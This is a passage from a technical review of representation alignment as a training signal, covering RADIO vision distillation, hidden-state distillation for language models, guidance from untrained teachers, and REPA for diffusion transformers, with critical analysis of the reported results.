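| ADE20K | 55.20 | 42.7 | 55.9 |
| VOC | 87.24 | 72.7 | 86.6 |
| NAVI | 63.44 | 49.40 | 64.4 |
| SPair | 60.57 | 42.60 | 58.7 |

The student comes close to the better teacher on every test and outperforms both on three. A faithful copy of either teacher could not outperform both, so combining them must have produced something that neither had alone. The student is also much smaller than DINOv3-7B, so a narrow student can learn a great deal from a wide teacher's features. Part of the difference from DeiT-Tiny may come from the nonlinear projectors and from the student's size, which is about a hundred times that of DeiT-Tiny.

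Adding the third teacher, SAM3, did not improve the scores on these benchmarks. It was added so that the student could replace SAM3's image encoder while the rest of SAM3 did the segmentation. In that role the student averaged 44.7 on a segmentation benchmark where SAM3 scores 54.1. The gap was small on one set of natural images (45.9 against 47.3) but large on sports equipment (46.5 against 65.5). High scores on general tests therefore don't mean that the student's features can replace the teacher's inside the teacher's own system.

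Much of the engineering in this line of work aims to keep the student from learning unwanted patterns from its teachers. In the first RADIO model, some teachers supplied targets at low resolution and another at high resolution. The student learned to switch between two kinds of representation depending on image size, which lowered the training loss but made the model erratic in use. Ranzinger and colleagues also found that teachers' patch features contain noise tied to fixed positions, such as the image border, and that a student trained with plain squared error reproduces these artefacts, first in the projector and then in its own features. To prevent this, they shift the image by a different random amount for the student and for each teacher, and compare only the patches that overlap, so the student can't predict where an artefact will fall.

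One teacher can also dominate the loss. For the summary tokens, versions before C-RADIOv4 used a cosine loss, which grows with how widely a teacher's vectors spread in direction. The average squared angle from the mean direction is 2.19 for DINOv3-7B and 0.69 for SigLIP2, so DINOv3 contributed far more to the loss. C-RADIOv4 divides each teacher's squared angular error by that teacher's spread. Zero-shot accuracy rose from 82.65% in the previous version to 83.09%, but C-RADIOv4 also changed the teachers and made other changes, so the report does not isolate the effect of any single change.

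*SigLino* (2025) extends this approach by training a student to match DINOv3 and SigLIP2 with a loss that includes relations among patches as well as patch features. With these methods, adding a teacher later requires going back to the old teachers or running another joint training stage. *GRAFT* addresses this limitation.

The RADIO results cannot show whether the teachers made the student learn faster or reach a better final result than it would have alone. Ranzinger and colleagues compare their students with other finished encoders, but not with a network of the same size trained without teachers on the same images and with the same amount of computation. The student also could not have matched the geometry of all three teachers at once, because they arrange images differently.

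## Language models trained to match another model's hidden states

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector called a hidden state for every token at every layer. Hidden states correspond to the patch features of a vision transformer, and the same alignment losses work on them. Vision encoders such as RADIO learn almost entirely by matching features, but developers of small language models usually rely on output distillation, so output distillation is again the baseline for judging hidden-state matching.

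### Smaller versions of BERT

BERT, which Google released in 2018, processes a whole passage at once and produces vectors useful for classification and search. In 2019 and 2020 several groups trained smaller, faster versions of it, and most matched the teacher's internal representations as well as its outputs. Patient KD used a student as wide as its teacher, so it could compare their normalized hidden states by squared error without a projector. DistilBERT did much the same with a cosine loss. TinyBERT also matched attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on every other token. MiniLM used relational matching, training the student to reproduce the similarities among the teacher's value vectors, which attention mixes together.

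The groups behind these models reported consistent gains, but Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026), in *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*, give reasons to doubt that the hidden-state term accounts for all of them. Most of the comparisons gave each method the same number of tokens, although some forms of hidden-state matching need more computation per token. The groups also rarely tuned plain output distillation as carefully as the method they were introducing. Most students were trained on a specific task or after pretraining, when the representations had already formed and gave a well-defined target. Yu, Wen and Mou concluded in 2025 that it hardly matters which student and teacher layers are paired. If so, the student probably doesn't benefit from copying the teacher's sequence of processing steps.

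There was almost no earlier work on matching hidden states in autoregressive models, which read from left to right and predict the next token. Guigon and colleagues found one study, with a 120-million-parameter GPT-2 teacher and an 82-million-parameter student. The student started with a subset of the teacher's layers, so it partly shared the teacher's geometry before any matching began.

### A hidden layer as an extra target in pretraining

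Guigon and colleagues ran the missing experiment in May 2026, with students that started from random weights. The teacher, which they trained on 106 billion tokens, is a model from Google's Gemma 3 family with 34 layers and hidden states of 2,560 numbers. They cut its vocabulary to 32,000 tokens, reducing it to 3.4 billion parameters. The smaller student has 123 million parameters, 18 layers and hidden states of 640 numbers, and trained on up to 108 billion tokens. (The paper's list of contributions gives 8 billion, but its method section and arithmetic give 108 billion.) The larger student has 735 million parameters, 26 layers and hidden states of 1,152 numbers, and trained on up to 168 billion tokens. All the text came from C4, a large collection of English web pages.

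They paired the teacher's middle layer with the student's middle layer, following FitNets. Using only one layer from each model also limits storage, because all 2,560 numbers in a hidden state must be stored, whereas for output distillation they stored only the 128 highest-scoring candidates for each token.

The alignment loss scales both vectors to unit length and takes their squared difference. For unit vectors, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos, so this is equivalent to a cosine loss. Without the scaling, much of the loss would have come from differences in magnitude. The mean squared size of the hidden states at the teacher's middle layer is about 300,000, compared with about 100,000 in a pretrained Gemma model with the same architecture as the smaller student.

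Guigon and colleagues tried two schedules:

- In the sequential version, the first 1% to 5% of the budget trains only the lower half of the student and a small nonlinear projector, with the teacher's middle layer as the sole target. The rest of the run is ordinary output distillation.
- In the joint version, the hidden-state term stays on for the whole run with a weight of 0.05 or 0.1, alongside the usual losses and with a linear projector.

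All runs for a given student used the same amount of computation, not counting what was used in advance to produce the teacher's outputs and hidden states. Excluding the teacher's computation is fair when comparing the distillation methods with each other, but it favours all of them over training on text alone.

The table gives results for the settings with the lowest loss on held-out C4 text. Log-perplexity is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the correct next token, and lower is better. Mean error is the average error rate on five tests of commonsense reasoning, science questions and word prediction.

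| | 123M, log-perplexity | 123M, mean error | 735M, log-perplexity | 735M, mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 3.063 | 49.6% | 2.639 | 39.7% |
| Output distillation | 3.005 | 47.9% | 2.609 | 38.3% |
| Outputs and hidden states jointly | 3.005 | 47.7% | 2.608 | 38.5% |
| Hidden states first, then outputs | 3.000 | 48.2% | 2.607 | 38.6% |

Output distillation clearly helps. Also matching hidden states improves log-perplexity by at most a further 0.005 and gives no consistent gain on the five tests. The hidden-state methods even had a small advantage, because the best setting for each came from 24 runs per student, compared with 12 for output distillation.

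The joint version's result may be weak evidence about matching hidden states. The paper defines the hidden-state term as a *mean* squared error. If that mean runs over the 2,560 entries of two unit vectors, the term can't exceed 4/2,560, or about 0.0016. Multiplied by a weight of 0.1, it contributes less than 0.0002, while the task loss is about 3. The code may scale the term differently, but if it follows the formula, the joint version was nearly the same as plain output distillation, and the almost identical log-perplexities would be expected. The sequential version avoids this problem because the hidden-state loss is the only loss in its first phase, and the optimizer largely cancels out the loss's overall scale.

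The sequential version had a small, consistent effect. Guigon and colleagues reported that it gave lower log-perplexity on C4 than output distillation in every configuration, with the same learning rate and other settings. In their full list of runs, however, it was better in 44 of 48 comparisons, tied in three and worse in one. They did not repeat runs with different random seeds, and each output-distillation run is used in two comparisons, so the 48 are not independent.

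The effect is smaller when the baseline works better. For the 735M student, the average gain is 0.016 at the lowest learning rate, 0.004 at the middle one and 0.001 at the highest, where output distillation generally does best. Raising only the learning rate, from the lowest to the middle value, improved one output-distillation run by 0.118. Guigon and colleagues suggest that matching the hidden layer first gives the student a better starting point without changing what it can eventually learn. The results fit this explanation, but the study had no control with an untrained teacher.

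The study covers one family of models, one matched layer and one corpus. Within those limits, it suggests that a well-tuned student gets nearly everything it can use from a larger teacher's outputs.

### A small teacher for the early layers of a large student

The opposite arrangement, a student larger than its teacher, is practical because small pretrained models are free to download. Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Late-to-Early Training*, use them to speed up the pretraining of much larger models. Their main student has 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers, and its teacher, SmolLM2-135M, has about a tenth as many parameters. A second student has 7 billion parameters and a teacher with 1.7 billion.

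At each step in the early part of training, both models read the same batch of text. For every token, the method takes the hidden state from the teacher's last layer and the hidden state from the student's third layer. It converts the student's vector to the teacher's width, scales both vectors to unit length, and adds their negative cosine similarity, weighted by λ, to the ordinary next-token loss. λ starts at 0.1 and falls linearly to zero at step 1,500, about a fifth of the way through a run of 20 billion tokens, after which the student trains without the teacher.

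The conversion between widths has no trainable parameters. It uses interpolation, as in shrinking an image, so each of the teacher's 576 entries is compared with a weighted average of two neighbouring entries among the student's 2,048. The student therefore has to reproduce the teacher's features in its own hidden states, in the same order as the teacher's units. In the 1.4B student, the interpolation uses only a little over half of the entries and leaves the rest unconstrained.

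Zhao and colleagues chose an early layer because they expect the student to become more capable than its teacher. Making the student's last layer resemble a weaker model's last layer would limit the student's improvement. Matching at the third layer leaves 21 further layers to refine the representations learned from the teacher.

They tested this by matching the teacher's middle or last layer to an early, middle or late layer of the student. Matching the teacher's last layer to an early student layer gave the highest average score on their tests and the lowest perplexity. The teacher's middle layer always worked less well than its last layer. Perplexity rose just after alignment ended in students aligned at a middle or late layer, but not in those aligned at an early layer. Aligning the third layer also worked better than aligning the first or the fifth. For a simplified network without nonlinearities,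 the paper derives an upper bound on the curvature that alignment adds to the loss, and this bound is smaller when the aligned layer is earlier. But the bound mostly counts the layers below the aligned one, so the experiments are better evidence for aligning an early layer.

The table shows average accuracy over nine tests. SALT, an earlier method, distils the small teacher's outputs only during the first stage of training. Zhao and colleagues ran it without its data-selection step and stopped the distillation at step 1,500, as in their own method.

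| | 1.4B student | 7B student |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41.6 | 43.3 |
| Output distillation throughout | 41.4 | 42.2 |
| Output distillation early only (SALT) | 42.9 | 44.7 |
| Late-to-Early Training, 67% of the steps | 42.5 | 43.9 |
| Late-to-Early Training, all steps | 43.6 | 45.5 |

The aligned students outperform fully trained ordinary students after two-thirds of the training steps. Zhao and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 1.6 times. The "nearly 5%" improvement they report for the 1.4B model is relative and amounts to 2.0 points. Using the teacher slows the early steps by about 8%, which lengthens the whole run by only 1.5%. These figures exclude the compute that the teacher's developers had already used to train it.

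Most of the gain doesn't depend on matching hidden states. SALT, which distills outputs early in training, improves on ordinary training by 1.3 and 1.4 points, and matching hidden states instead increases the gain to 2.0 and 2.2. Output distillation does worse than ordinary training unless it stops early, so timing matters at least as much as what is matched. Zhao and colleagues tried several values of λ, stopping points and layers for their own method but did no separate hyperparameter search for SALT.

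More than half of the 1.4B student's gain comes from BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. The ordinary model scored 47.9% on it, below the 50% expected from random guessing, and the aligned model scored 57.3%. On the other eight tests, the average gain is about 1.0 point for Late-to-Early Training and 0.8 for SALT. The 7B result is more robust, with a gain of 1.9 points without BoolQ, compared with 0.9 for SALT.

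These scores also come from early in training. The 7B model saw 20 billion tokens, fewer than three per parameter, while compute-optimal training, the starting point for Guigon and colleagues' budgets, uses about 20 per parameter. At this stage, the ordinary 7B model averages only 1.7 points more than the ordinary 1.4B model and slightly less than the aligned 1.4B model. The experiments therefore show faster early learning with alignment, but they don't show whether the lead would last through a long run. Zhao and colleagues call for tests with a trillion tokens.

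Their other results suggest that too much alignment harms the model. Values of λ above 0.1 lowered the final scores. Keeping the alignment term on until step 3,000 instead of 1,500 gave a better model at around 5 billion tokens but a worse one at the end of training.

The results also depended on the teacher. The 1.4B student still improved with OPT-125M or Pythia-160M as the teacher, but it averaged 40.7 with GPT-2 Small and 41.1 with GPT-2 Medium, both below the 41.6 of ordinary training. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2's older and possibly poorer training data. If any extra loss on the third layer acted as a useful regularizer, GPT-2 should have helped too, so the benefit seems to depend on what the teacher has learned.

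This conflicts less with the study by Guigon and colleagues than it first appears to. The student models in that study already learned from the outputs of a much stronger teacher, so matching a hidden layer could add little. They also matched the teacher's middle layer, which was the weaker source in Zhao and colleagues' tests. In both studies, the clearest gains came from matching hidden states at the start of training and then stopping.

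### Anchoring a model to its own earlier geometry

The teachers so far were separate models, whose geometry the student had to learn from scratch. The teacher can also be an earlier version of the same model. The student then starts with the teacher's geometry, and the alignment loss keeps it from drifting while it learns something new.

Peng, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Retrain—Align*, use hidden-state matching to turn autoregressive models into diffusion language models. An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, from left to right. Their kind of diffusion language model starts from masked positions and fills them in over several rounds, in any order. This requires bidirectional attention, which lets each position draw on the text to both its left and its right. Earlier conversions also started from autoregressive weights but let the hidden states change freely.

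Peng and colleagues start with a pretrained model from Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. They freeze the original as the teacher and train a copy as the student, removing the restriction that each token in the student may attend only to earlier ones. At each step, the student reads a text with a random share of its tokens masked and predicts the missing tokens, while the teacher reads the complete text from left to right. The alignment loss is the cosine loss between the two models' hidden states, averaged over layers and weighted by λ = 10. Both models have the same shape, and the student starts with the teacher's order of units, so the method needs no projector.

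Peng and colleagues trained on a collection of about 50 billion tokens that includes code-focused instruction data, and tested on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. They measured pass@10, the share of problems for which at least one of ten attempts works. After 200,000 steps, alignment had raised pass@10 from 24.9% to 31.0% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and from 31.1% to 40.5% for one with 1.7 billion, or roughly ten and fifteen more problems solved. The aligned model also led throughout training, and they report speed-ups of up to four times.

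Pass@10 depended strongly on the anchor's strength, λ. For the smaller model, it was 22.6% at λ = 1, 26.8% at 5, 31.0% at 10 and 29.3% at 20. The result at λ = 1 is below the 24.9% reached without alignment, but by fewer than four problems. Replacing the cosine loss with squared error gave 25.0%, almost the same as no alignment. Peng and colleagues suggest that squared error mainly responds to the lengths of the vectors, which vary across layers and tokens.

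The best layers to align differ from those in Late-to-Early Training. Aligning only the lowest third of the layers gave 25.0%, again no real gain, while the middle third gave 31.1% and the top third 31.7%. Aligning every layer gave 31.0%, but it did best when the model had only one attempt per problem, with 18.0% against 9.0% for the top third alone. The difference from Late-to-Early Training makes sense because a student meant to surpass a weak teacher needs upper layers that are free to differ from the teacher's, while a converted model is meant to keep what the original model learned, much of which lies in the middle and upper layers.

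Peng and colleagues interpret the gain as a sign that the model keeps its representation of language and only has to learn a new way of writing. Two further results fit this interpretation. Training on a random sample of 0.8 billion tokens, repeated to fill the same number of steps, worked better than training on all 50 billion. Freezing the token embeddings and the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, about doubled training speed and slightly improved the score.

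Besides preserving representations, the alignment term adds a prediction task at masked positions. The paper's main text applies the term at all positions, but its appendix and code apply it only at masked ones. There, the teacher's input includes the word that is masked in the student's, so the student must predict features of that word to match the teacher's vector. These features are a richer target than the word itself, and part of the gain may come from this extra task, as in ordinary distillation.

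A simpler way of limiting drift might have worked just as well. Both the aligned and the unaligned students used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, which can quickly overwrite pretrained weights. Zhao and colleagues used the same peak rate to train their 7B model from scratch. The published runs do not include an unaligned student with a lower learning rate, one with a penalty on weight changes, or one with frozen blocks (the freezing runs all include alignment). It is therefore unclear how much of the benefit is specific to the teacher's representation geometry.

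Peng and colleagues also converted a 4B autoregressive model into a diffusion model and compared it with Dream-7B, another diffusion model that started from autoregressive weights. On HumanEval, a programming test, their model solved 61.6% of problems within ten attempts, against 59.2% for Dream, but only 30.5% with one attempt, against 56.7%. On MBPP, a second programming test, it solved 37.0% within ten attempts, against 56.2% for Dream. Because the two models also differ in data and base model, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of alignment, and the matched runs at 0.6B and 1.7B are better evidence for the method.

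### One network aligned with itself in another mode

*Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (Draxler, Geyer and colleagues, 2026) uses the same network, at the same moment of training, as both teacher and student. The network has two modes that share almost all of their weights: an autoregressive mode, which reads text and predicts each next token, and a parallel mode, which produces a block of tokens in one pass.

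Predicting several tokens in parallel is hard because the tokens have to fit together. If a sentence could continue with "New York" or "Los Angeles", a model that predicts both words independently may write "New Angeles". Draxler and colleagues avoid this by giving each position a random vector that determines its token. Each position also receives the random vectors before it, so its prediction can take into account what the earlier positions will produce. During training, the autoregressive mode takes the real text as input and selects random vectors that correspond to its tokens, and the parallel mode has to reconstruct the text from those vectors in blocks of 16 tokens.

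The alignment loss compares the two modes at positions that predict the same token. It applies a trainable affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) to the parallel mode's hidden state at one layer, then compares the result by cosine similarity with the autoregressive mode's hidden state at a later layer. As in Late-to-Early Training, an earlier layer of the student learns from a later layer of the teacher. The loss sends no gradient through the teacher's vector, so it only pulls the parallel mode towards the autoregressive one. The teacher's geometry still changes during training because the two modes share weights. Draxler and colleagues discard the map after training.

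They report that alignment reaches the same decoding quality with about half the training compute. This is not necessarily a larger effect than the few points or thousandths of a point in the other studies, because those are differences in quality, not compute. When a learning curve has nearly flattened, a small difference in quality corresponds to a large difference in training time.

Their own scaling law shows how large the distortion can be. It estimates R, the average number of tokens that the network reconstructs correctly per pass:

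R ≈ 1 + 1.05 · n^0.120 · d^0.094 / β^0.16

Here n is the number of parameters outside the embeddings, in hundreds of millions, and d is the number of training tokens, in tens of billions. β is the ratio of tokens that the network processes autoregressively to tokens that it decodes in parallel. With β = 1, a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, R is about 2.72, and with half the tokens it is about 2.61. If alignment halves the training needed to reach a given R, it saves money for whoever pays for the training. For a fixed amount of training, though, it raises R by only about 4%, which is all that a user waiting for an answer would notice.

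The small gains reported by Guigon and colleagues can also be converted into token savings, using a law that Draxler and colleagues fitted for next-token loss. Near 168 billion tokens, the 0.002 improvement in loss that hidden-state matching added for the 735M student is equivalent to saving about 3% of the tokens, and the 0.030 improvement from output distillation is equivalent to saving about 35%. The two groups used different text and vocabularies, so these figures are rough, but the ratio between them is informative.

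The measured speed-up also depends on when in training the runs are compared. Most training runs lower the learning rate towards the end, and the loss then drops noticeably because large steps had kept the weights from settling. Before that drop, an unaligned run may need many more steps to reach the aligned run's score, yet lowering its learning rate might close most of the gap with little extra training. A speed-up measured mid-training can therefore be much larger than the speed-up between two finished models. To measure the speed-up between finished models, researchers need separate runs of different lengths, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule.

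## Borrowing the geometry of a different architecture, trained or untrained

FitNets used a teacher's hidden layer to train students that were too deep to learn from labels alone. Subramaniam and colleagues use alignment for the same purpose with a wider range of students, such as fully connected networks that overfit on photographs and recurrent networks that fail to retain information over long sequences. The teacher has a different architecture that suits the task better. They call the method guidance, and they run nearly every experiment twice, once with a trained teacher and once with a teacher that still has its random starting weights. They first posted the work in October 2024 and presented a revised version at NeurIPS 2025, with the same main results and some new experiments.

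### The set-up and the results

Training minimizes the student's cross-entropy plus one unweighted 1 − CKA term for each matched pair of layers. The method pairs teacher layer i, counting from zero, with the student layer nearest to i(t − 1)/(l − 1), which spreads the teacher's l layers evenly over the student's t layers. It computes each CKA value on 256 inputs. Larger batches would give better estimates, but both networks' activations have to fit in memory together. Subramaniam and colleagues tried five learning rates for each setting, then trained for 100 epochs with five random seeds.

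Three of the students are image classifiers. One is a deep fully connected network with 50 layers of 2,048 units, another is a wide fully connected network with three layers of 8,192 units, and the third is ResNet-50 without its skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so help gradients reach the early layers. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a running summary, has to copy its input or predict the next token of Wikipedia text. A small transformer has to solve parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones.

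The image scores below are top-5 accuracies on ImageNet, meaning the percentage of images for which the right class is among the network's five best guesses. Random guessing gives 0.5%. Lower perplexity is better.

| Student and task | Teacher (own score when trained) | No teacher | Trained teacher | Untrained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep fully connected, ImageNet | ResNet-18 (89.24%) | 1.65% | 7.50% | 13.10% |
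| Wide fully connected, ImageNet | ResNet-18 (89.24%) | 34.09% | 43.01% | 39.47% |
| Convolutional without skips, ImageNet | ResNet-50 (92.99%) | 70.02% | 78.91% | 68.17% |
| Recurrent, copying | Transformer (96.98%) | 14.35% | 23.27% | 42.56% |
| Recurrent, text perplexity | Transformer (34.15) | 69.19 | 40.01 | 59.61 |
| Recurrent, text perplexity, larger run (2025) | Transformer (33.10) | 89.13 | 36.91 | 47.17 |
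| Transformer, parity | Recurrent (100%) | 71.98% | 78.49% | 70.38% |

A trained teacher helped in every row, while an untrained one helped in five of the seven.

### What an untrained teacher can pass on

Even an untrained network represents some inputs as more similar than others. In a wide fully connected layer with random weights, the similarity between two images' activations depends only on the lengths of the two pixel vectors and their inner product. Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way would leave this geometry unchanged, so the layer makes no use of which pixels are neighbours. A random convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position and responds to local patterns, so scrambling the pixels would change which images it places close together.

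The convolutional network's Gram matrix therefore reflects its architecture, and a CKA loss can push a fully connected student to reproduce that matrix. But the student receives only the similarities among images, not the local connections or repeated filters that produced them, so it has to find its own weights that give a similar result.

A language model's architecture also affects its geometry before training. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal* (Pasquiou et al.) found that untrained models explain a significant amount of the brain's response to text, because identical words get similar vectors and evoke similar brain responses. An untrained LSTM, a type of recurrent network, did better than the untrained transformers because context changed its vectors less.

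An untrained teacher can't pass on anything that depends on the labels or on the statistics of the data, such as which textures distinguish one animal from another.

### Where the architecture was enough

The untrained teacher did better than the trained one for the deep fully connected network and for copying. In copying, an untrained transformer that gets about 1% on the task raised the recurrent network to 42.56%, while a trained one that gets 97% raised it only to 23.27%. Subramaniam and colleagues suggest that random features are easier to match, and in most settings the student's CKA with an untrained teacher did rise faster. But this can't fully explain the results, because in language modelling the recurrent network also matched the untrained transformer faster, yet ended with a worse perplexity. Perhaps the trained transformer's geometry reflects how it copies, by looking back directly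 at earlier tokens, which a recurrent network can't do.

The untrained teacher's advantage also depends on the alignment loss. With RSA in place of CKA, the deep fully connected network reached 11.02% with the trained ResNet-18 and 11.74% with the untrained one, a gap of 0.7 points compared with 5.6 under CKA. The larger gap therefore reflects how CKA behaves as a training loss as much as the information in the teacher's representations.

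Architecture and learned features both contributed for the wide fully connected network and for language modelling. The untrained ResNet-18 improved the wide network by 5.4 points, compared with 8.9 for the trained one. (The text of the 2024 version puts the untrained teacher ahead here too, but that version's table shows the reverse.) In language modelling, the untrained transformer achieved about 27% of the trained one's improvement in log-perplexity in the smaller run and about 72% in the larger one. Without a teacher, the recurrent network did worse in the larger run than in the smaller, so an untrained teacher probably had more of a training problem to fix.

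The convolutional network without skip connections improved only with a trained teacher, whose learned features were necessary. The trained ResNet-50 raised its accuracy by 8.9 points, and the untrained one lowered it by 1.9, which is within the error bars. Subramaniam and colleagues point out that this student is already convolutional, so an untrained ResNet-50 can add little, and they infer that skip connections affect a network's geometry only once it has been trained. Extra gradients alone don't explain the trained teacher's gain, because the untrained teacher also supplied them to every matched layer and brought no improvement.

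The parity result is weaker. The transformer gained 6.5 points from a trained recurrent teacher, but the standard errors of the two scores are 3.2 and 2.2, so the gain is less than twice the standard error of the difference. Subramaniam and colleagues think the untrained teacher failed because an untrained recurrent network is much worse at parity than a trained one, with 2.32% accuracy against 100%. The 2.32% figure is odd, because guessing on a yes-or-no question gives about 50%, and flipping the answers of a network that is wrong 98% of the time would make it right 98% of the time.

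### Feeding the teacher noise

In another experiment, the student, a deep fully connected network, saw photographs while its untrained ResNet-18 teacher received new random noise at every step. The student still performed much better than it did without a teacher and did not overfit, although its accuracy was lower than when both networks saw the same images. Subramaniam and colleagues take this as proof that guidance transfers an architectural bias, since the teacher's activations held no information about the photographs.

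The formula for CKA suggests a less exciting explanation. Let K be the centred Gram matrix of the student's layer and L the teacher's, so that CKA is the cosine between K and L. The noise images are interchangeable, so on average no two of them are closer than any other two. The average of L/‖L‖ therefore has one value all along its diagonal and another value everywhere else. The entries of K sum to zero because K is centred, so the constant off the diagonal has no effect beyond changing the weight of the diagonal, and

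average CKA = c · tr(K) / ‖K‖

where tr(K) is the sum of K's diagonal entries and c is a constant for each teacher layer. The square of tr(K)/‖K‖ is a common measure of how many dimensions a set of points effectively occupies. For a batch of 256 it can be at most 255, which happens when all the points are equally far apart.

When the teacher's input is noise, the alignment term on average rewards the student for spreading its images over many dimensions, however they are arranged. The teacher's architecture enters only through c, which sets the strength of that reward. A penalty on low-dimensional activations, with no teacher, should have much the same effect and would take little compute to test. The noise experiment shows that much of the protection against overfitting doesn't require a ResNet's way of arranging photographs, though the extra accuracy with real images might require it.

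*Random Teachers are Good Teachers* (2023) gives a second reason for caution. Its teacher is also untrained, but the student has essentially the same architecture, starts close to the teacher's weights, and learns to match the teacher's outputs without labels. Across all the tasks tested, a linear probe was still more accurate on the student's features than on the teacher's. The teacher had no learned knowledge to pass on and no architectural bias that the student lacked, so the improvement must have come from the training process itself. Some of the gain from an untrained ResNet could also come from the training process. An untrained fully connected teacher would be a good test, because it supplies the same kind of training signal without convolutional bias.

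Judging by that study, random outputs can improve a student's features when the student starts close to its teacher. This limits a claim about output distillation in MIT CSAIL's *Guided learning lets "untrainable" neural networks realize their potential*, a news article about guidance from the group's own institute. The article says that distillation from an untrained teacher failed completely because the teacher's outputs carried no meaningful signal, while guidance still helped. That failure is easy to believe for a student that has a different architecture and has to classify images. The 2025 version of the guidance paper also reports better results for guidance than for output distillation when the teachers are trained.

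### Whether the student makes the teacher's mistakes

If a student takes on its teacher's bias, it should also get the same images wrong. Comparing errors is a better test than the CKA score, which Davari and colleagues showed can change a great deal while a network's behaviour hardly changes. Subramaniam and colleagues trained one deep fully connected network with ResNet-18 as its teacher and another with ViT-B-16, a vision transformer, and compared their errors.

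Two networks that are often right will agree on many images by chance, and so will two that are often wrong. Error consistency corrects for this. If the networks have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and make independent errors, the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong is expected to be

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

With c_obs for the share actually observed, the score is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

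A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Before guidance, the errors of the two fully connected students were related very differently from those of their teachers, ResNet-18 and ViT-B-16. After guidance, the students had the same κ with each other as the teachers have with each other. Subramaniam and colleagues conclude that each student adopted its own teacher's bias and did not just improve in some general way.

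The result suggests that the choice of teacher affected the students' errors. But two pairs of networks can have the same κ and still fail on entirely different images, so equal values don't show that each student resembles its teacher. More direct evidence would be a student having a higher κ with its own teacher than with the other teacher.

Low accuracy also makes κ harder to interpret. Suppose two students each classify 5% of images correctly. They would agree on 90.5% of images by chance, nearly always because both are wrong. If one student is also correct on half of the images the other gets right, c_obs is 95% and κ is about 0.47. The score then depends on a small set of images, probably the easiest ones, and may be weak evidence of how the networks would treat the rest.

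### Removing the teacher after 150 steps

Subramaniam and colleagues also stopped using the ResNet to guide the deep fully connected network after 150 steps, an arbitrarily chosen number. By then the student had seen 38,400 images, about 3% of one pass through ImageNet. It trained on labels alone after that and still did not overfit. In the 2025 version, the student aligned with an untrained ResNet for 300 steps before ordinary training began, and it did about as well as with guidance throughout. MIT CSAIL describes such a warm-up with random noise as the input. If both networks receive the same noise, the student can learn something about how a ResNet arranges its inputs, which it could not do when only the teacher received noise.

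This makes guidance take far less computation and memory, because the teacher needs no training and adds to the load for only a tiny part of the run.

Subramaniam and colleagues infer that deep fully connected networks have a better initialization than the usual random one, and that the teacher moves the student there. In a narrow sense, such an initialization must exist, because the weights at step 150 are one. Its existence isn't very surprising, since a convolutional layer is a fully connected layer in which most weights are zero and the others repeat, so a wide enough fully connected network could start out as a convolutional one. Layers of 2,048 units are far too narrow to do this exactly for full-size photographs. It would be more useful to know how good the starting point is and whether anyone can construct it without a teacher.

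On the first question, the best guided deep network reaches only 13.10%, far behind the wide one, which reaches 34.09% with no teacher. Guidance undoes some of the harm from stacking 50 plain layers, but using three wide layers avoids more of it. Subramaniam and colleagues say they have overcome only the first obstacle for fully connected networks and that making them good at vision will need further work. The recurrent language model is a stronger case, because its trained teacher closed over three-quarters of its log-perplexity gap to the transformer. Even there, an LSTM would have been a natural comparison, since its design addresses the vanishing gradients that make plain recurrent networks hard to train.

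The runs also ended before convergence and used a constant learning rate. Lowering the rate at the end might have helped the guided and unguided students by different amounts.

A good deal of work has gone into constructing better initializations directly, although the 2024 version states that no known method finds them. The *‘MLP NN’ directory*, an online bibliography on fully connected networks, lists several schemes for training deep networks from better starting weights, including Fixup, ZerO and Deep Kernel Shaping. Other methods pass some data through the network and rescale its weights so that all units learn at about the same rate. Even a first round of training on random labels can speed up later learning, because the weights come to reflect the main directions in which the images vary. The main experiments compare guidance with training the same student without a teacher, but not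 with these methods or with heavier dropout and data augmentation tuned equally well. If one of these alternatives prevented overfitting as well as guidance does, the experiments would still show that the usual initialization is poor, but there would be little reason to credit the improvement to a borrowed geometry.

Later work has developed both the warm-up and the use of a teacher throughout training. *GIM*, an MIT thesis by Duitama Cortes, evaluates guidance that stops early in training for deep fully connected networks and proposes it as an initialization method. His supervisor, Boris Katz, also worked on the original paper, so the thesis is not an independent replication.

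*Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025), from the same group, starts with the teacher itself and replaces it part by part with components of a different architecture, trying to preserve its performance, until nothing of the original design remains. The starting network can again be trained or untrained. Developers could use this method to train an architecture that learns easily and then deploy one that runs more efficiently. For a trained starting network, success would show that the new architecture can implement a solution that another architecture learned. Conversions that start with an untrained network bear on a separate question, whether the new architecture could have learned that solution by itself from a better starting point.

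## Aligning diffusion transformers with pretrained vision encoders

Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Alignment for Generation*, found that an image generator can benefit from the representation geometry of a network that has learned to recognize images. Their method, REPA, adds an alignment loss to the generator's training, with a pretrained vision encoder as the teacher. They reported that one large generator then needed less than a seventeenth of the usual training to reach the same score.

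### How a diffusion transformer learns, and how researchers score it

In training, a diffusion model receives images mixed with random noise and learns to separate the two. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Doing this on raw pixels takes a lot of computation, so most of these models work on compressed images. A frozen autoencoder turns an image of 256 by 256 pixels into a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers per cell, which is 48 times smaller, and can turn such a grid back into an image.

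SiT, the model in most of the REPA experiments, mixes a compressed image z with noise ε of the same shape:

z_t = (1 − t) z + t ε

The time t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network takes z_t as input and predicts the velocity v = ε − z, the direction in which the mixture moves as t increases. The task loss is the squared error of this prediction. To generate an image, the sampler follows the predicted velocities backwards from t = 1 to t = 0. These experiments use 250 sampling steps.

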